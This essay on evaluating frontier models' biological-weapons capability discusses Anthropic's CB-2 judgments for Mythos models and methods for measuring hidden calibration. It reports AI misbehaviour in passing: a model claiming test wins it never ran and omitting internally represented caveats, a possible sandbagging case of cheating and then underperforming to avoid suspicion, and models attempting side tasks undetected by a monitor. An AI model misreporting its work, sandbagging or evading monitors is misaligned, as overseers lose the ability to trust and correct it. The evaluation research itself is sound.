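Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the threshold for novel weapons CB-2. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of such weapons, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold for help with known weapons.

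The table shows what experts reported about four successive models. The first three rows come from Anthropic's own accounts, starting with its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The last row comes from passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review of Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Calibration problems reported |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, and misjudged how complex an experiment should be |
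| Mythos 5 | Stated quantities with the same confidence whether it had found, interpolated or invented them |
| Mythos 5.1 | Gave unhedged estimates, including yield and dose figures that proved to be guesses |
| Mythos 5.2 | Overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered |

Anthropic called its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. In one exercise, teams that paired biologists with language-model experts planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic thinks the specialists kept a modest advantage because they could spot small technical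 problems. For instance, they noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

Anthropic named four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably fell short, but objected that the decision relied heavily on the subjective views of a few people. Only three chemistry experts had rated the model. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources on one automated design task, and were concerned that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence.

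Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion for Mythos 5.2, but he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability and asked what result would have changed the conclusion. Measuring calibration could partly answer that question, because a developer could state in advance how well calibrated a model must be before calibration stops counting as a limitation. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic also cited poor calibration, in this case of task scope, as one reason Opus 5 was the weaker model.

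### Poor reporting or poor judgment

The experts mostly complained that the models sounded too certain, which ordinary training often causes, and nothing in this evidence suggests that Anthropic suppressed its models' confidence. But a model whose answers all sound equally certain poses the same problem for an evaluator as one that always gives 50% as its confidence.

The experts used "calibration" for two problems. One is how certain the model sounds about a claim, as when it states an invented figure as confidently as a sourced one. The other is scientific judgment, such as whether an idea is new or a plan is too complicated. A reporting fault alone could explain the first problem, but it could explain the second only if the model represents the right judgment internally and fails to express it.

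There is some reason to suspect that the invented figures reflect a fault in how the model reports its confidence. Anthropic reports that chemists testing Mythos 5 could identify the quantities it had invented only by recalculating them, and that its estimates changed when they asked again. If invented quantities vary more than sourced ones, repeating the question could help tell them apart. Suppose a model gives the yield of one harmless reaction as 76–80% across ten fresh sessions and the yield of another as anything from 5% to 60%. It may sound equally sure of both, but the second figure is more likely to be a guess. An evaluator could test this method on quantities with known values.

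Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, and found cases where Mythos 5.1's activations contained information missing from its text. In one coding session, the model could not run code but reported that its new game strategy had won in test runs. The descriptions at that point indicated that it had never run the tests. In other cases, the model left out a caveat that was represented as important in its activations. These examples came mostly from conversations already flagged as concerning, and the activations came from an early version of the model. The examples show that such gaps occur, but not how often they occur on biology questions.

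In a narrow biology test, Anthropic asked its models for the probability that each of 1,000 modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Without training data or a specialized protein model, Mythos 5.1 ranked the shells better than any other model tested, as measured by AUROC. So it can rank uncertain biological outcomes when the question is well defined. But Anthropic did not ask for the probability that the model's own answers were correct.

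Other findings suggest a real limit in the models' judgment. Mythos 5.1 kept proposing the same design however people prompted it, so agreement between its answers could make a weak idea look reliable. Better prompting reduced some failures, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. Mythos 5 sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan but carried it out anyway. This is ambiguous, because a user who asked for a review first might have received the warning, though a model working alone would still have made the mistake.

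Retractions are ambiguous too. Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. It might have had doubts that it didn't volunteer, or it might have just given way. An evaluator could find out by challenging sound plans as well as flawed ones. Suppose half the plans are sound, and the model retracts 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones. Then 78% of the plans it stands by are sound, up from 50% before the challenge, so challenging it helps identify sound plans. If it retracts 80% of both, the share stays at 50%.

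On balance, the evidence makes a reporting fault more plausible for individual figures than for novelty and strategy. If an evaluator recovered a good confidence signal for those figures, it would undermine two of Anthropic's four reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2: poor calibration and errors that take expertise to catch. The signal would not supply ideas that the model never proposes, so the model would probably still fall short of CB-2, but by a smaller margin.

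Measuring that margin is difficult because Anthropic could not test in the laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Without laboratory results, nobody can calculate an AUROC for the designs. An evaluator can measure calibration on component questions with known answers, but good calibration on those questions may not carry over to a novel design.

### What existing checks cover

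Anthropic's experts generally tested an earlier helpful-only version of each model, because the ordinary version refuses many hazardous requests. The training that removes refusals could also change how a model expresses certainty. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the final model, although it saw similar weaknesses in both. Some of the poor calibration may therefore come from the test version, in which case the released model would be more useful to an expert than the tests suggested. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in its assessment. Evaluators can address this by measuring AUROC and ECE for both versions on questions that neither refuses.

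Anthropic also looks for sandbagging. For Mythos Preview, another Claude model graded 1,000 evaluation transcripts for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged. Anthropic found one possible case, in which Mythos Preview had cheated on a task and then submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked 500 transcripts from automated CB-1 tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader can detect sandbagging, finding none in 500 random transcripts means the rate is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

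These checks concern answers and effort. A grader that reads one transcript at a time cannot detect flattened confidence, because detecting it requires comparing stated confidence with correctness across many answers. Developers could add this comparison to automated tests that already score answers. They would need to ask for confidence after each answer, so that the request could not change the answer.

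Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring selection. Anthropic prompted Mythos Preview to attempt a harmful side task only when confident that a monitor would not notice. On one set of tasks, the model made fewer attempts, and a larger share succeeded undetected. On another set, it also made fewer attempts, but it chose the wrong tasks, and a smaller share succeeded undetected. This approach measures selective precision from a model's choices, without asking it to state its confidence. An evaluator could adapt it to science questions by letting a model choose which ones to answer and penalizing errors.

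A model's awareness of being tested complicates all these measurements. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its general-release counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Models may also suspect a test without saying so. In one long simulated conversation about emotional support, decoding Mythos 5.1's activations produced a description of a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one, and should still compare its stated confidence across settings.

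### Reading the methods together

An evaluator who uses every method will have up to four AUROC figures for the same hazardous questions. In the table, "high" means clearly above 0.5 and "low" means close to it. The fine-tuned figure is the AUROC of the confidence the model states after it has been trained to report its confidence.

| Stated | Sampled | Probed | Fine-tuned | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
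|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Stated confidence is informative | Check ECE within each hazardous topic |
| Low | High | High | High | A flat report hides a usable signal | Repeat on matched harmless questions |
| Low | Low | High | High | The model repeats its errors, or the probe has learned which topics are hard | Calculate AUROC within single topics |
| Low | High | Low | High | The probe did not transfer to the hazardous questions | Refit it at other layers with some hazardous labels |
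| Low | Low | Low | High | The training labels taught the signal | Train a control model on the same labels |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | There is no usable signal, or the model is withholding answers | Elicit better answers, then repeat every measurement |

The experts' comments on the Mythos models are only impressions, and they are mainly relevant to the first column. The comments are not enough to tell the second row from the last, although the two rows have very different implications for misuse.

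Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same questions and answer key. A faulty key can lower all four figures, and differences in difficulty between topics can raise them. The evaluator should therefore calculate each figure within topics and have a second expert check a sample of the key.

When the methods disagree, averaging their AUROCs would understate what a misuser could achieve with the best method. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If three methods are equally good and their estimated AUROCs have independent standard errors of 0.05, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use half the questions to choose a method and the other half to measure its AUROC.

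### Matching the estimate to a misuser's access

The relevant estimate depends on what a misuser can do with the model.

| Access | Signals available | Estimate to use |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per question | The text of the reply | Stated confidence |
| Repeated queries | Agreement between replies | Sampling, with as many replies as a misuser could obtain |
| Token probabilities | Agreement and the probabilities | The better of the two, or a combination |
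| Open or stolen weights | All of these, activations and further training | The best result from any method, including probes and fine-tuning |

Repeated queries are cheap. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 20 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $1.60. Safeguards are a greater obstacle to misuse than price. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Asking a hazardous question 20 times also gives Anthropic's classifiers 20 chances to block the request.

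Those safeguards can also affect how much repeated answers disagree. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead. Repeated answers could therefore come from two models, and disagreement between them would not mean that either model was unsure. An evaluator should sample from both the deployed system and the underlying model.

Stolen weights would bypass these protections. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not think such actors are currently prioritizing this. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, so the estimate for open weights is more relevant to it than to CB-1. Even a team with the weights may lack labelled hazardous questions, so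 the evaluator should report separate estimates for probes trained only on harmless questions and probes trained with hazardous labels.

Evaluators still have to decide whether to judge a deployed model by what its users can see or by what someone could extract. Using what users can see keeps the assessment close to the harm they could do. An estimate that requires activations and expert labels is weak evidence of what someone with only a chat window could do, and treating that person as if they had both could lead to needless restrictions on legitimate research. Anthropic likewise gives less weight to impressive evaluation results, partly because getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise that many users lack.

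Access to a model's hidden confidence can change after the release decision. A user can find a way around a classifier, a developer can add token probabilities to its interface, and nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. Extraction methods may also become easier to use. An evaluator who judges a model only by its visible confidence could therefore approve a release that becomes unsafe without any change to the model. Anthropic already distinguishes a model's underlying capabilities from what general users experience, and chooses which version to test based on the purpose of the test.

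The estimate of what someone could extract from a model should guide decisions about whether it has crossed a capability threshold and how well its weights need protecting. The choice of safeguards for a particular service can depend on the estimate of what its users could obtain, with a margin for safeguards that fail. An intermediate result can be acted on before a model reaches the final threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 based on the removal of bottlenecks. A reliable way to pick out a model's correct answers could count as removing a bottleneck, since it would reduce the need for an expert to check the model's answers.

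### A proposed validation experiment

Evaluators cannot check their estimates against a frontier model's true latent calibration on hazardous questions, because nobody knows it. They could test every method against known values by expanding the experiment suggested for probes and fine-tuning.

Researchers would take an open model whose stated confidence is already informative, or train one to state its confidence informatively. They would choose two harmless subjects as stand-ins, such as food chemistry and plant biology, and write several thousand questions with reliable answers. For each question, they would record the model's answers, stated confidence, token probabilities and activations. They would then train the model to state 50% confidence on every food chemistry question and to keep stating its original confidence on plant biology questions.

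Before continuing, the researchers would confirm that accuracy in food chemistry had changed by no more than, say, two percentage points, and that the AUROC of stated confidence had fallen close to 0.5. As a control, they would give a second copy of the model the same amount of training with its original confidence values.

A separate team would receive both copies without knowing which was which. The team would fit its probes and curves mainly on plant biology, with only a few dozen labelled food-chemistry questions, as it would if labelled hazardous questions were scarce. It would also judge whether each copy's confidence had been flattened. The unflattened copy would show how often the methods raise a false alarm, as the benign models do in the auditing game.

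To score each method, the researchers would calculate how much of the original discrimination it recovered:

$$R = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{recovered}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

Suppose the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 before the flattening, and agreement between its answers has an AUROC of 0.71 afterwards. Then $R$ is 0.21/0.28, or 0.75. The researchers would also need the AUROC of agreement before the flattening. If that was 0.72, the flattening barely lowered it, and most of the shortfall comes from the method itself.

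The researchers would also compare the recovered and original confidence for each question whose answer had not changed, and calculate ECE on the test set. About 1,000 test questions would be enough to detect a large loss of discrimination but not a small one.

The test would be more informative if it included models whose confidence had been flattened in different ways. One model could state 95% for everything, which is closer to what the experts noticed in the Mythos models. Another could flatten its confidence only in response to a system prompt. A third, harder case could be a model penalized during training whenever a probe could still predict which of its answers were right. If a method recovered the signal from the first two models but not the third, evaluators would know that a low result from that method doesn't prove there is no signal.

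Success would not show that the methods work on every frontier model. Deliberate training on a small model may leave a simpler trace than months of ordinary training on a large one, and harmless questions may produce different errors from hazardous ones. But if a method could not recover a known signal under these favourable conditions, its results on a hazardous subject should not reassure anyone.

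### What to disclose and what to restrict

In a public report, the evaluator should state which version of the model they tested, how many questions they used, how they asked for confidence and what safeguards were active. For each broad domain, they should give accuracy and the AUROC and ECE of stated confidence, all with margins of error, and list the methods they used to look for a better signal. They should also state what access to the model each estimate assumes and what result would have changed the decision. An evaluator who did not measure latent calibration should say so, and should not treat poor stated confidence as evidence that a misuser could not select good answers.

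Some details would directly help someone trying to misuse the model. A list of hazardous questions showing which ones the model got right would serve as an answer key. A trained probe or confidence adapter could pick out the answers likely to be correct, and so could a precise rule, such as the level of agreement above which 92% of answers on a particular topic are correct. A breakdown by narrow topic would show where the model is most reliable. Developers should restrict access to these details and to the questions themselves.

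Independent assessors need to see the full results. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision had only the public evidence, so they could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was plausible but could not check the data behind it. A developer could give the full results to a government institute or a vetted outside evaluator and allow it to publish its own conclusion. The public version could give selective precision as a range, such as 80–95% at half coverage, without revealing the signal or cut-off that produced it.
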